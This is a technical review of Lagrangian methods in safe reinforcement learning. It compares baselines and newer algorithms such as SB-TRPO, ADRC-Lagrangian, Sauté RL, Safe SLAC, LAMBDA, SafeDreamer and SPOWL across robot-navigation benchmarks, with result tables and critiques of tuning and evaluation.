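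| OmniSafe | PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO, PID control | None clearly; PPO-Sauté and TRPO-Sauté within the limit on 6 and 7 of 8, but with almost no reward | PPO-Lagrangian within the limit on 3 of 8, with very large spreads in cost |
| CRAX | PPO-Lagrangian, PID control, SAC-Lagrangian | P3O with 8 wins, FOCOPS with 6 | PPO-Lagrangian within the limit in 23 of 24 cases, but only 2 wins |

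PPO-Lagrangian met the limit more often than any other algorithm on level 1 navigation in Safety-Gymnasium and over all tasks in CRAX. In OmniSafe it exceeded the limit on most navigation tasks, and the Sauté algorithms met the limit more often but earned almost no reward. When PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit, its reward was usually low, sometimes because the robot hardly attempted the task. TRPO-Lagrangian tends to earn more reward, as it did in 2019, but adheres to the limit less strictly. CRAX does not include TRPO-Lagrangian.

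CPO also did poorly on navigation tasks in later benchmarks. It exceeded the cost limit on 12 of 20 level 1 tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and on all eight in OmniSafe, so the 2019 result was not specific to OpenAI's code. CPO did well on the velocity tasks, where the cost depends only on the robot's speed.

The other competing algorithms rank much less consistently across suites. P3O exceeded the limit on every navigation task in OmniSafe and earned almost no reward, but it had more wins than any other algorithm in CRAX. FOCOPS met the limit on 7 of 20 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and 1 of 8 in OmniSafe, but did best on several navigation tasks in CRAX. The suites differ in tasks, code, settings and training length (a CRAX run is 50 times as long as an OmniSafe run), so it isn't clear which difference changed the rankings.

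## Lagrangian methods as baselines: when they are strong and when weak

Researchers who propose a safe reinforcement learning algorithm usually compare it with PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian or SAC-Lagrangian. Recent papers are mostly critical of these baselines. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) says that PPO-Lagrangian "often collapses to poor reward, poor safety, or both". *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that ADRC Lagrangian methods produce up to 74% fewer violations than existing multiplier updates. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that off-policy Lagrangian methods oscillate and repeatedly exceed the safety limit. But in CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit more often than any other algorithm compared.

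The table covers a sample of nine papers, six of them from 2025 or 2026. It lists the baseline's own reward and cost.

| Paper | Baseline and settings | Task and set-up | Reward | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | PPO-Lagrangian, tuned by hand | 18 Safety Gym tasks, d = 25, 10 or 100 million steps | 24% of PPO's | Close to d | Safe, but low reward |
| Yang and colleagues | SAC-Lagrangian | Point robot with a fixed goal, d = 15, 3 million steps | 0.27 | 14.3 | Safe on average, very costly worst episodes |
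| Wu and colleagues | SAC with PID control | Online advertising, week 4 | 58 (CAL: 226) | 23% of targets missed (CAL: 17%) | Weak |
| Gao and colleagues | PID Lagrangian | Eight tasks, d = 25, 10 million steps | Similar to MICE's or lower | More violations than MICE | Underestimates cost |
| *SGPC* | TD3-Lagrangian, OmniSafe defaults | PointGoal1, d = 25 | 23.5 | 24.1 | Feasible here, but not on Hopper |
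| Tomilin and colleagues | PPO-Lagrangian, library defaults | Point Goal at Level 2, d = 25, 500 million steps | 16.7 | 7.3 | Safest overall, rarely the highest reward |
| Wagner and colleagues | PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO defaults | Point Goal at level 2, d = 0, 20 million steps | 2.8 | 42 | Often collapses |
| Zhang and colleagues | PPO with PID control, OmniSafe defaults | Hopper velocity, d = 25 | 1,366 | 23.9 | Over the limit in 40% of episodes |
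| Cheng and colleagues | SAC-Lagrangian and others | Safety Gym and velocity tasks | High on some tasks | Over the limit on some tasks | Unstable |

Of the nine papers, only the two benchmark studies, by Ray and colleagues and by Tomilin and colleagues, judge a Lagrangian method mainly favorably on safety. The other seven each propose a new algorithm, which gave the researchers a reason to tune it more carefully than the baseline. These papers also often test for more than the Lagrangian method is designed to achieve, such as zero cost, few violations during training, or a limit on the worst episodes. On-policy versions look strongest when judged only on whether the final policy's average cost is near 25.

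### A cost limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues want policies that never do anything unsafe, so they set d = 0 for every baseline. Since cost cannot be negative, neither can Ĵ_C − d, so λ can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues argue that this makes results depend heavily on λ's starting value. A small starting value permits unsafe behavior, and a large one can leave the policy permanently too cautious.

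The baselines kept SafePO's default multiplier settings, under which a steady violation could raise λ to about 35 over the 1,000 training epochs. Reward would then have less than 3% of the weight in the combined advantage, and it would not regain the lost weight if the policy became safe late in training.

A weak penalty probably doesn't explain PPO-Lagrangian's final cost of 42 on Point Goal, since λ should have been large by then. Poor cost estimates seem a more likely cause. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradients explain part of the violations that remain with every method on the harder tasks.

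SB-TRPO, their alternative, chooses a new balance between reward and cost at each update:

1. It computes the TRPO step that raises reward most and the step of the same allowed size that lowers cost most.
2. It requires the update to achieve at least a fraction β of the largest possible cost reduction, with β = 0.75 in the main experiments.
3. It mixes the two steps, using only as much of the cost step as this requirement needs.

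Suppose the reward step would raise the estimated cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 3. The update then has to lower cost by 2.25, so the mixture is 81% cost step and 19% reward step. At β = 1 the algorithm always takes the step with the largest estimated cost reduction, as CPO does when it is far over the limit. A smaller β leaves some room to improve reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for finite problems with exact updates and β below 1, the policy converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward at that cost.

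The table gives average reward, with cost in brackets, over five runs of 20 million steps. The navigation tasks are at level 2.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 8.7 (22) | 13 (18) | 7.5 (0.28) |
| Point Push | −0.47 (27) | −0.65 (9.3) | 0.43 (8.0) |
| Car Push | −0.20 (34) | −0.21 (6.3) | 0.53 (14) |
| Point Goal | 2.8 (42) | 0.11 (17) | 2.4 (18) |
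| Car Goal | 2.6 (54) | 0.29 (16) | 2.1 (18) |
| Hopper Velocity | 890 (2.9) | 160 (2.1) | 860 (0.0003) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 40 (6.5) | 21 (6.3) | 49 (0.87) |

On the two Goal tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward than SB-TRPO but incurred more than twice the cost, while TRPO-Lagrangian matched SB-TRPO's cost but earned almost no reward. None of the three came close to zero cost on these tasks. "Collapse" describes the Push tasks well but not Car Circle, where TRPO-Lagrangian earned the most reward. Its cost on Car Circle was 18 ± 33, so a few high-cost runs probably account for much of it.

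Wagner and colleagues tuned SB-TRPO more than the baselines. They chose its β after a light search between 0.6 and 0.9 but left the baselines at SafePO's defaults, which probably suit a cost limit of 25 better than a limit of zero. SB-TRPO also computed its steps with less damping and with 50 iterations of the approximate solver, compared with 15 for TRPO-Lagrangian, which might have benefited from the same settings. In SB-TRPO's favor, they used one value of β for all seven tasks, and the other values they tried mostly traded reward for safety at a steady rate.

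Some baselines were also trained with a limit of 15. The next table gives RCPO's "safe reward", the average return counting any episode with a cost as zero. The share of episodes with no cost is in brackets.

| Task | RCPO, d = 0 | RCPO, d = 15 | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 10 (90%) | 9.4 (61%) | 7.5 (99%) |
| Point Push | −0.48 (84%) | 0.43 (60%) | 0.33 (79%) |
| Point Goal | −0.01 (85%) | 1.0 (71%) | 1.6 (68%) |
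| Swimmer Velocity | 7.0 (67%) | 0 (0%) | 48 (98%) |

With the looser limit, RCPO became a fairly good baseline on Point Goal but a useless one on Swimmer, where it incurred some cost in every episode. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the limit is a poor parameter to tune. They estimate that the violation a method needs in order to learn ranges from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on the velocity tasks. That is a fair objection to using one limit for every task, but they tried only 0 and 15, and choosing the better of the two for each task would already have made RCPO a stronger baseline.

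### The same algorithm in two papers

Wagner et al. and Zhang et al. each trained RCPO and PPO with PID control on the velocity tasks. The table gives reward, with cost in brackets.

| Task and algorithm | Wagner and colleagues, d = 0 | Zhang and colleagues, d = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, RCPO | 470 (0.97) | 1,555 (37.5) |
| Hopper, PPO with PID control | 1,000 (0.08) | 1,366 (23.9) |
| Swimmer, PPO with PID control | 0.71 (0.04) | 30.1 (22.4) |

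RCPO's reward on Hopper was more than three times as high in one paper as in the other. Network size cannot explain the difference, because both papers used two hidden layers of 64 units. Their PID controllers also had the same proportional and integral gains, 0.1 and 0.01.

The cost limit is the obvious difference, but it should not reduce reward much on a velocity task, since a robot that stays just under the speed limit incurs no cost. In Wagner and colleagues' own runs, CUP earned 1,400 on Hopper at a cost of 0.43, so a high reward was possible at almost no cost. RCPO did not achieve this, probably because its multiplier could not fall.

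The results also depend on the measure. Wagner and colleagues averaged the last 50 episodes of training, while Zhang and colleagues took their RCPO figures from the final policies, with three runs per algorithm. Those final policies met the cost limit. Averaged over training, the same runs had a return of 1,248 and a cost of 23.2, which exceeds the limit by half. The papers also used different code, SafePO in one and OmniSafe in the other, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the other differences.

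PPO-Lagrangian's Hopper scores were similar at two different cost limits. It earned 890 ± 507 at d = 0 in Wagner and colleagues' tests and 962 ± 753 at d = 25 in OmniSafe's benchmark. With spreads this large, chance differences between runs could completely hide the effect of the limit.

### ADRC-Lagrangian and the meaning of fewer violations

Zhang and colleagues argue that plain multipliers respond too late and that PID gains that work on one task may fail on another. They adapt active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from control engineering, to the multiplier update. Their update keeps the three PID terms but makes two changes.

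The controller compares cost with a moving target r(t), which starts at the current cost and approaches d smoothly. If the cost starts at x₀ and is not yet changing, the target is:

r(t) = d + (x₀ − d)(1 + kt)e^(−kt)

With d = 25, x₀ = 75 and k = 0.1, the target is about 62 at t = 10, 35 at t = 30 and 27 at t = 50, so the multiplier is updated to reduce a large violation gradually.

The controller also estimates, from past costs and multipliers, how much of the change in cost is not due to λ, and corrects λ for this "disturbance". In the final formula, the correction amounts to PID gains that depend on an observer gain ω. The algorithm raises ω when cost responds more sharply than expected, so the user doesn't have to set ω.

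The experiments covered 12 navigation tasks and four base algorithms, with five runs per setting and d = 25. The table shows PPO's results on four of the tasks. Each entry is the share of training episodes over the limit, with average training cost in brackets.

| Task | Plain multiplier | PID control | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% (84.1) | 85% (69.0) | 50% (34.2) |
| CarCircle | 47% (33.5) | 53% (31.2) | 21% (18.9) |
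| RacecarGoal | 81% (54.2) | 72% (49.0) | 47% (30.1) |
| RacecarPush | 58% (35.5) | 71% (49.7) | 47% (29.4) |

ADRC clearly reduced cost during PPO training on these tasks. The gains were smaller with the off-policy algorithms. On CarButton, DDPG and TD3 exceeded the limit in about 99% of episodes under every update. There was often little to improve with the four-legged Ant robot. For example, plain PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in only 0.2% of episodes on AntButton.

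The share of episodes over the limit is a harsh measure for a Lagrangian method, because a policy with an average cost of exactly 25 satisfies the constraint but may exceed 25 in about half its episodes. An algorithm can lower this share just by staying further below the limit, and ADRC often did. With TRPO on Hopper, it cut average cost from 24.4 to 12.0 and violations from 39% to 1%, but reward also fell by a quarter compared with PID control. On HalfCheetah, adding ADRC to RCPO removed all violations during training but lowered the final policy's reward from 2,297 to 1,642. A plain multiplier with a lower limit might have reduced violations at a similar loss of reward, but Zhang and colleagues do not include that baseline. The Swimmer results are better evidence for ADRC, since TRPO's final reward rose from 28.7 to 36.3 while its cost fell.

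The PID baseline and ADRC also used different gains. The PID baseline's integral gain stayed at OmniSafe's default of 0.01. ADRC's integral gain is 0.1 × ω, and the algorithm estimates a lower bound for ω from the largest jumps in cost. If the estimated cost sensitivity were 1, for example, ω would have to be at least 90 and the integral gain at least 9. Part of ADRC's advantage may therefore come from a much more aggressive controller. Stooke and colleagues had already found that faster plain updates reduce oscillation but also lower reward somewhat.

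Zhang and colleagues tested ADRC with ω fixed so that its gains matched the PID baseline's. On RacecarGoal, this version still had fewer violations than PID control, so the moving target seems to help. On CarButton with PPO, both had violation rates of almost 100%.

Their baseline figures also disagree with one another:

- TRPO-Lagrangian exceeds the limit in 64% of episodes on RacecarGoal in the main results and in 87% in the sensitivity tests.
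- PPO-Lagrangian's rate on CarPush is 68% in one table and 46% in another, so the baseline moves by nearly as much as the 26 points that separate it from ADRC in the main results.
- The same DDPG and TD3 numbers appear under CarPush in one table and under CarGoal in another, with the plain and PID rows exchanged.

ADRC also needs tuning. Every tested setting beat the PID baseline on RacecarGoal, but on CarPush with PPO, raising one gain from 0.1 to 1 increased the violation rate from 16% to 86%, worse than either baseline. Moving-target speeds of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 gave violation rates of 16%, 57% and 12%, an irregular pattern that suggests a lot of chance variation.

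Primal-dual optimization (PDO), an older Lagrangian method, also did well in the final evaluation, with the highest reward (2,469) and lowest cost (5.8) of seven algorithms on HalfCheetah. The best ADRC variant had a reward of 2,394 and a cost of 14.6. But PDO violated the limit in 32% of training episodes, so the ranking depends on whether safety during training matters.

### Off-policy baselines

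Cheng and colleagues' criticism concerns off-policy methods, which depend most on learned cost estimates. Their algorithm, Augmented Lagrangian-Guided Diffusion (ALGD), replaces SAC's bell-shaped action distribution with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action through several small corrections. The policy can then give high probability to several separate actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

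The model aims to choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(−E/β), where β controls randomness. Here E is a score that should be low for good actions. The ordinary Lagrangian would give:

E = −Q_R + λ(Q_C − d)

Cheng and colleagues found that training with this score was unstable, because errors in the critics and swings in λ both distort it. ALGD instead uses the augmented Lagrangian, the same kind of quadratic penalty as CAL:

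E = −Q_R + (max(0, λ + ρ(Q_C − d))² − λ²) / 2ρ

With λ = 1 and ρ = 2, an action whose estimated cost is 0.5 above the limit d gets a penalty of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and an action 0.5 below the limit gets a bonus of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The penalty therefore increases faster above the limit and matters less below it. Cheng and colleagues state that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But when λ is positive, the two scores agree only for actions whose estimated cost is exactly d, so the probabilities of other actions should still shift.

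The baselines for ALGD were SAC-Lagrangian, SAC with an augmented Lagrangian, CAL, PPO-Lagrangian and a method that keeps the robot inside an estimated safe region. On PointButton1, PointButton2 and HalfCheetah, several Lagrangian baselines earned high rewards but substantially exceeded the safety limit. ALGD met the limit on every task and earned competitive rewards. It also needed far fewer environment steps than PPO-Lagrangian, as expected of an off-policy algorithm.

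Cheng and colleagues found that adding the quadratic penalty to SAC did not help consistently, but Wu and colleagues found that CAL oscillated severely without it. These results may be compatible, because the penalty acts only on the violation the critic estimates, and CAL also uses a cautious upper estimate of cost. ALGD averages several cost critics, so its advantage over SAC-Lagrangian may not come from the diffusion model alone.

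Off-policy Lagrangian baselines are not always weak, though. SAC-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit in CRAX, where its multiplier λ was updated from measured cost. The choice of cost signal used to update λ matters a lot, and the name "SAC-Lagrangian" does not specify it.

### A limit on every episode

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim to keep the total cost of every episode under the limit, rather than only the average. No setting of λ can provide this directly. They point out that an ordinary Lagrangian policy chooses its action from the current state alone, which doesn't include the cost already incurred in the episode. With a cost limit of d = 25, the robot behaves the same in a given state after 24 unsafe steps as after none.

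Their remedy is to add the remaining allowance z to the state. It starts at d, and after each step it becomes:

z′ = (z − c) / γ

Here c is the cost of the step and γ the discount factor for cost. Once z falls below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal reward for the rest of the episode. Any standard algorithm can then train on the modified task without a multiplier, and the policy can learn to be more careful as its allowance runs out. If the agent sees many starting values of z in training, a single policy can serve a range of limits. Sootla and colleagues prove that the modified problem still obeys the Bellman equation, so ordinary critics can learn its value function.

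A Lagrangian baseline should do worse than Sauté on a per-episode limit because its policy does not observe how much of the cost budget remains, and better tuning would not change that. Lowering the cost limit d could make violations rarer, but it would restrict the policy in every episode, including those that have incurred little cost. However, Sauté's poor results in OmniSafe and CRAX suggest that it is not yet a better choice in practice.

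### Undertuned, or hard to tune?

New algorithms may look good because researchers run the Lagrangian baselines with default settings. The best evidence comes from CRAX, where a smaller clipping range, a setting unrelated to the multiplier, raised PPO-Lagrangian's score on Point Push above FOCOPS's default score. Wagner et al. and Zhang et al. both used library defaults for their baselines but tried several settings of their own methods.

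The opposite argument is that needing this much tuning is itself a weakness. When the hazards are real, each trial run adds unsafe steps. Trying ten settings for 10 million steps each would mean 2.5 million unsafe steps if every run stayed exactly at d = 25. Tuning in simulation uses only computing time.

The evidence only partly supports the second argument. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian's reward depended more on ordinary PPO settings than on the multiplier's settings, and rival methods built on PPO also depend on those PPO settings. The multiplier also needs less tuning than a fixed penalty. In the sweep by Spoor and colleagues, the fixed penalty broke the limit more often, even after a search for the best weight. The newer methods also have sensitive settings, such as ADRC's gains and CAL's quadratic coefficient.

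Undertuning therefore seems a good explanation for many of the low rewards, especially on navigation tasks at d = 25. A fairer comparison would give every algorithm the same number of tuning runs and let the Lagrangian baseline train with a cost limit below the one used to evaluate it.

Poor tuning explains less of a Lagrangian baseline's weakness when the cost limit d is zero. A better initial value or learning rate for the multiplier λ can still help, but no choice of either lets the plain update lower the penalty once the policy is safe.

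## Lagrangian constraints in agents that learn a world model

Most of the algorithms described so far learn only from steps the robot actually takes. An agent with a world model also learns to predict the results of its actions, and it can train or plan on those predictions. It should therefore need fewer real steps, including unsafe ones, but part of its cost signal comes from the model.

### Imagined rollouts

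A latent world model usually has three parts. An encoder compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state. In Safe SLAC, the observation is a camera image of 12,288 numbers and the latent state has 232. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Other networks predict the reward and cost of each latent state.

These networks train on stored sequences of real steps. The actor can then train on imagined rollouts. The program encodes a stored observation, lets the actor choose an action, predicts the next latent state, and repeats this for H steps, often 15, without using the environment. The imagined cost return adds up the predicted costs and relies on the cost critic for everything after the last step:

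Ĵ_C = ĉ_0 + γĉ_1 + … + γ^(H−1)ĉ_(H−1) + γ^H V_C(z_H)

Here ĉ_t is the predicted cost of step t and z_H is the last latent state. Suppose γ = 0.995, H = 15, the model predicts one unsafe step at t = 5, and the critic estimates a discounted future cost of 3 from z_H. The estimated cost return is 0.98 + 2.78 = 3.76, so the critic supplies about three quarters of it. If cost is spread evenly over a long episode, the critic's share is γ^H, or 93%. With short rollouts, errors in the cost critic therefore affect most of the estimate.

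### Updating λ from imagined or real episodes

When an actor trains on rollouts from a world model, its penalty depends on the imagined cost return. Updates to the multiplier λ can use either that same return or the cost measured in real episodes.

The imagined signal is much less noisy. SafeDreamer, described below, draws 64 stored sequences of 16 steps per update, enough to start 1,024 rollouts, while a real episode gives one cost total per 1,000 steps. But the imagined signal's accuracy depends on the model's, and unsafe steps are rare. A model that never predicts a cost is right 97.5% of the time if 25 steps in 1,000 are unsafe, and 99.8% of the time if only 2 are. The model also gets fewer useful examples as the policy becomes safer.

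Suppose the cost limit d is 25 and a robot incurs a cost of 24 per episode from floor hazards, which the model predicts correctly, and 16 from moving objects, which the model misses. If λ follows the imagined cost of 24, it falls, although the real cost is 40. If λ follows the real cost, it rises until the robot has cut its floor-hazard cost to 9. The robot then meets the limit only by being overcautious around floor hazards, because λ multiplies a predicted cost of zero near moving objects.

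Rollouts are also too short for their summed cost to be compared directly with an episode's cost limit. A 15-step rollout with a cost of at most 1 per step can never exceed 15, so with a limit of d = 25, λ would stay at zero. One solution is to add the critic's estimate of the cost after the rollout ends and convert the limit to match. Another is to scale the rollout's cost up to the length of the episode. For a 1,000-step episode the factor is about 67, so one predicted unsafe step counts as 67, while a hazard 20 steps away is not counted at all. Updating λ from the cost of real episodes requires no conversion.

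### Safe SLAC: a latent state without imagination

Safe SLAC, by Hogewind and colleagues, uses the world model only to give the agent a better state. A forward-facing camera doesn't show what is behind the robot, so one image is not enough to act on. The encoder combines each new image with the previous latent state and action, so the latent state can still represent a hazard that has left the picture. The model also predicts whether the next step will be unsafe, so the latent state has to contain information about safety.

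An off-policy actor-critic, essentially SAC-Lagrangian, then trains on these latent states using stored real steps. It updates λ from real episode cost because of the critic bias described earlier. Training begins with 60,000 steps of random actions and 30,000 updates of the model alone.

Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on the six-task subset of Safety Gym, with a cost limit of d = 25 and three runs per task, and reported the scores as curves and bar charts. Safe SLAC met the limit on nearly every task and earned more reward than LAMBDA, its closest competitor, on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2 it needed about 40% more steps to match LAMBDA but kept improving up to 2 million steps. On DoggoGoal1 it earned far more than any other method, at a mean cost slightly above the limit. On PointPush1 it was safe but earned little, probably because the box blocks the camera while the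 robot pushes it, and baselines that used sensor readings did much better.

The paper gives two learning rates for λ, 0.000002 in the text and 0.0002 in the list of settings. Given the sensitivity described earlier, a reproduction that uses the wrong one could perform much worse than the original.

### LAMBDA: the worst of several models

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA. Like the Dreamer agents it builds on, LAMBDA trains its actor on imagined rollouts. It learns a distribution over world models rather than a single model, and samples five models from it. It runs the actor's rollouts in each sampled model and trains the critics on the highest reward return and the highest cost return of the five.

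LAMBDA uses the highest of its five models' cost estimates. If they are 20, 22, 23, 24 and 28, it uses 28, so λ rises at a limit of 25 even though the average estimate is 23.4. If the estimates are normally distributed, the highest of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. This is more cautious than CAL, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, which adds a margin of 0.5 standard deviations on most tasks. LAMBDA also uses the highest reward estimate, which encourages the agent to try actions whose value is uncertain.

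LAMBDA updates λ from imagined 15-step cost returns using an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty, as CAL does. LAMBDA also gives unsafe steps extra weight when training the cost predictor, which should help with rare costs. Its pessimism, which takes the highest cost estimate from five sampled models, can compensate for model error only where those models disagree, so it doesn't help when all five fail to predict a hazard.

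The experiments used the same six tasks, with camera images and 1 to 2 million steps. Hogewind and colleagues argue that LAMBDA is too cautious, since its policies leave part of the cost limit unused and its reward on PointGoal2 stops rising before 1 million steps. LAMBDA also needs more computation. A million steps on PointGoal1 took 13 hours and 20 minutes, compared with 10 hours and 14 minutes for Safe SLAC on the same hardware.

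### SafeDreamer: a planner, a multiplier, or both

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) aim for almost no cost. They build on DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, and test three variants. One chooses actions with a planner, one adds a Lagrange multiplier to the planner, and one trains an actor with a multiplier and doesn't plan.

At each decision, the planner works as follows:

1. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions from a bell curve.
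2. The world model predicts the rewards and costs of each sequence. The planner divides the total cost by 15 and multiplies it by the episode length.
3. If enough sequences have a scaled cost below d, the planner ranks these safe sequences by reward. Otherwise it ranks all the sequences by cost, lowest first.
4. It fits a new bell curve to the best sequences, repeats the process six times, and executes the first action of a sequence drawn from the final curve.

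Huang and colleagues set the cost limit d to 2. With 1,000-step episodes, a plan then counts as safe only if its predicted cost over 15 steps is below 0.03. Even at d = 25 the threshold would be 0.375, so a single confidently predicted unsafe step would rule out a plan. The planner therefore almost prohibits predicted violations, whereas a Lagrangian policy can use its cost limit wherever doing so yields the most reward. A limit of zero would not work with images, because the cost model outputs small positive values even in safe states, so no plan would qualify.

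The planner predicts only 15 steps ahead, so the variant with a multiplier ranks safe sequences by reward minus λ times a cost return that includes the cost critic's estimate of later costs. A PID controller sets λ from real episode cost, as in Stooke and colleagues' method. However, λ is capped at 0.1 and the proportional gain is also 0.1, so an episode only one unit over the limit is enough to raise λ to its maximum. In practice, λ probably behaves more like an on/off switch than a finely adjusted weight.

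The published pseudocode adds each rise in cost, rather than each violation, to the controller's running sum, so the sum can never fall. Once these rises total 30, λ would stay at its maximum even if every later episode had no cost. This may be an error in the pseudocode, since the paper's text describes the update as the standard one.

The variant without a planner resembles LAMBDA. Its actor trains on 15-step rollouts, and an augmented Lagrangian updates λ from imagined cost. To get closer to zero cost, Huang and colleagues compare d with the sum of the cost returns over the rollout instead of their average, which makes the constraint 15 times stricter. If cost is evenly spread and each decision lasts one step, then with γ = 0.997 and d = 2 the average would permit about 6 unsafe steps in 1,000, while the sum permits about 0.4.

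SafeDreamer's main tests used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images as input, over five runs and 2 million steps. Its actor variant earned rewards similar to those of model-based methods such as LAMBDA while reducing cost by 94.3%. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of unconstrained DreamerV3 with near-zero cost.

In the Car-Racing driving task, where a skidding wheel counts as unsafe, the actor variant earned a reward of 763.1 at a cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3 earned 775.1 at a cost of 580.1. In the harder FormulaOne task, the actor variant earned 25.3 at a cost of 0.43, and DreamerV3 earned 32.2 at a cost of 56.4. The constraint reduced reward by about 2% in Car-Racing and 21% in FormulaOne.

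The comparison with earlier world-model agents is less convincing. Huang and colleagues ran LAMBDA and Safe SLAC at d = 2, although the settings for both had been chosen for d = 25. They also list a λ learning rate of 0.0002 for Safe SLAC, a hundred times the rate in the text of its original paper. They attribute Safe SLAC's remaining cost to inaccuracies in its world model, but a multiplier that changed too quickly could also have contributed.

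### SPOWL: thresholds that follow the policy

SPOWL, the algorithm in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, also combines a Lagrangian policy with a planner, but it has no fixed planning threshold. Its world model comes from TD-MPC2, an agent that predicts latent states, rewards and values without reconstructing observations. SPOWL adds a network that predicts cost and five critics that estimate future cost.

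The policy maximizes reward and entropy under an augmented Lagrangian. The updates to λ depend on how the cost critics' average estimate over states from the replay buffer compares with a limit of 0.1. If the cost discount is 0.99, this limit corresponds to about one unsafe step per 1,000. The updates to λ therefore have the weaknesses of an off-policy cost critic, even though the agent has a world model.

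SPOWL's planner looks only three steps ahead and adds the critics' estimates at the end. It first simulates action sequences from the policy and averages their reward and cost. A new sequence qualifies only if its reward is at least the average and its cost is no higher than the average. If the policy's sequences average a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.4, a sequence with a reward of 12 and a cost of 0.3 qualifies, but one with a reward of 15 and a cost of 0.5 does not. SPOWL then executes the planned action only if the critics score it no worse than the policy's own action on both reward and cost.

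The cost limit affects this procedure only through the policy, so if λ is too low and the policy becomes riskier, the planner's threshold also loosens.

The table gives rewards after 5 million steps, with cost in brackets. All the agents used sensor readings, not images.

| Task | TD-MPC2, no constraint | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian, d = 2 | PPO-Lagrangian, d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
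| PointGoal1 | 27.5 (52.3) | 26.9 (1.5) | 12.0 (10.3) | 8.5 (13.5) | 14.5 (19.7) |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 (179.0) | 13.7 (4.8) | 5.2 (0) | 1.8 (35.9) | 2.0 (33.7) |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 (34.2) | 18.7 (1.8) | 12.5 (7.3) | 1.5 (33.5) | 4.4 (24.2) |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 (103.3) | 10.0 (5.4) | 0.1 (0.3) | 0.2 (43.7) | 3.7 (33.6) |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 (51.2) | 31.3 (1.0) | 6.6 (0) | 3.5 (7.5) | 18.4 (30.5) |
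| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 (72.6) | 19.0 (0.3) | 1.1 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (21.8) |
| AntGoal1 | 61.0 (70.9) | 38.9 (2.0) | 0.2 (0) | 0.2 (0) | 5.1 (23.6) |

SPOWL earned the most reward of the constrained agents on every task in the table, with a cost of at most 5.4. Its most impressive result is on DoggoGoal1, where PPO-Lagrangian again learned nothing. Safety still reduces reward a lot on the harder tasks, and on PointButton1 SPOWL earned less than a third of TD-MPC2's reward.

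SafeDreamer did much worse here than in its own paper, where it matched DreamerV3 on PointGoal1 with images. It scored low on AntGoal1 because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and AntGoal1 episodes can end sooner, so it could not begin collecting data. SafeDreamer had a lower cost rate than SPOWL on five of the seven tasks, but it earned hardly any reward on most of them.

### A multiplier for robots that follow instructions

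*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a Lagrangian constraint to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It trains the network on world-model rollouts with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each attempt against a group of others instead of using a critic. It normalizes the reward and cost advantages separately, subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, and updates λ from the average violation in the batch.

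Without a cost critic, bootstrapping error cannot distort the multiplier λ. But the costs come from the world model's rollouts, so a hazard the model fails to predict affects neither the penalty nor λ. Normalizing reward and cost separately can also distort the effective weight on cost, as in PPO-Lagrangian.

### How many steps a world model saves

LAMBDA trained for far fewer steps than on-policy Lagrangian methods, using 1 to 2 million on tasks where Ray and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian for 10 million, or 100 million for the Doggo robot. The baselines also had the advantage of sensor readings, while LAMBDA had only images.

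SPOWL's cost rate on PointGoal1 was 0.0133, or about 66,000 unsafe steps over 5 million. PPO-Lagrangian with d = 25 had a cost rate of 0.0361, or about 180,000 unsafe steps. An agent that ends training with almost no cost can therefore still take many unsafe steps while learning. The SPOWL paper lists violations early in training as a limitation.

The advantage of world models over off-policy Lagrangian methods is less clear. In the *SGPC* experiments, TD3-Lagrangian reached a reward of 23.5 on PointGoal1 at a cost of 24.1 within 3 million steps. SPOWL reached a slightly higher reward of 26.9 at a far lower cost of 1.5, but after 5 million steps. The two results also come from different code and cost limits. Neither the SafeDreamer nor the SPOWL comparison includes SAC-Lagrangian or TD3-Lagrangian on sensor readings, so part of the sample efficiency credited to world models may come from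 reusing old data.

Training with fewer environment steps doesn't necessarily take less time. Safe SLAC needed over ten hours for a million steps when learning from images, while unconstrained PPO in CRAX took 13 minutes for 500 million steps when learning from sensor readings. The tasks and hardware differ, but a world model is most useful where each step is expensive or dangerous, as on a real robot.

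### What the ablations credit

Most of SafeDreamer's ablations suggest that the quality of the world model matters. On PointGoal1, when Huang and colleagues removed the image-reconstruction term from the model's training loss, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall. On PointGoal2, a larger latent state led to lower cost. Giving unsafe steps more weight in the cost predictor's loss also seemed to help, which makes sense given how rare costs are.

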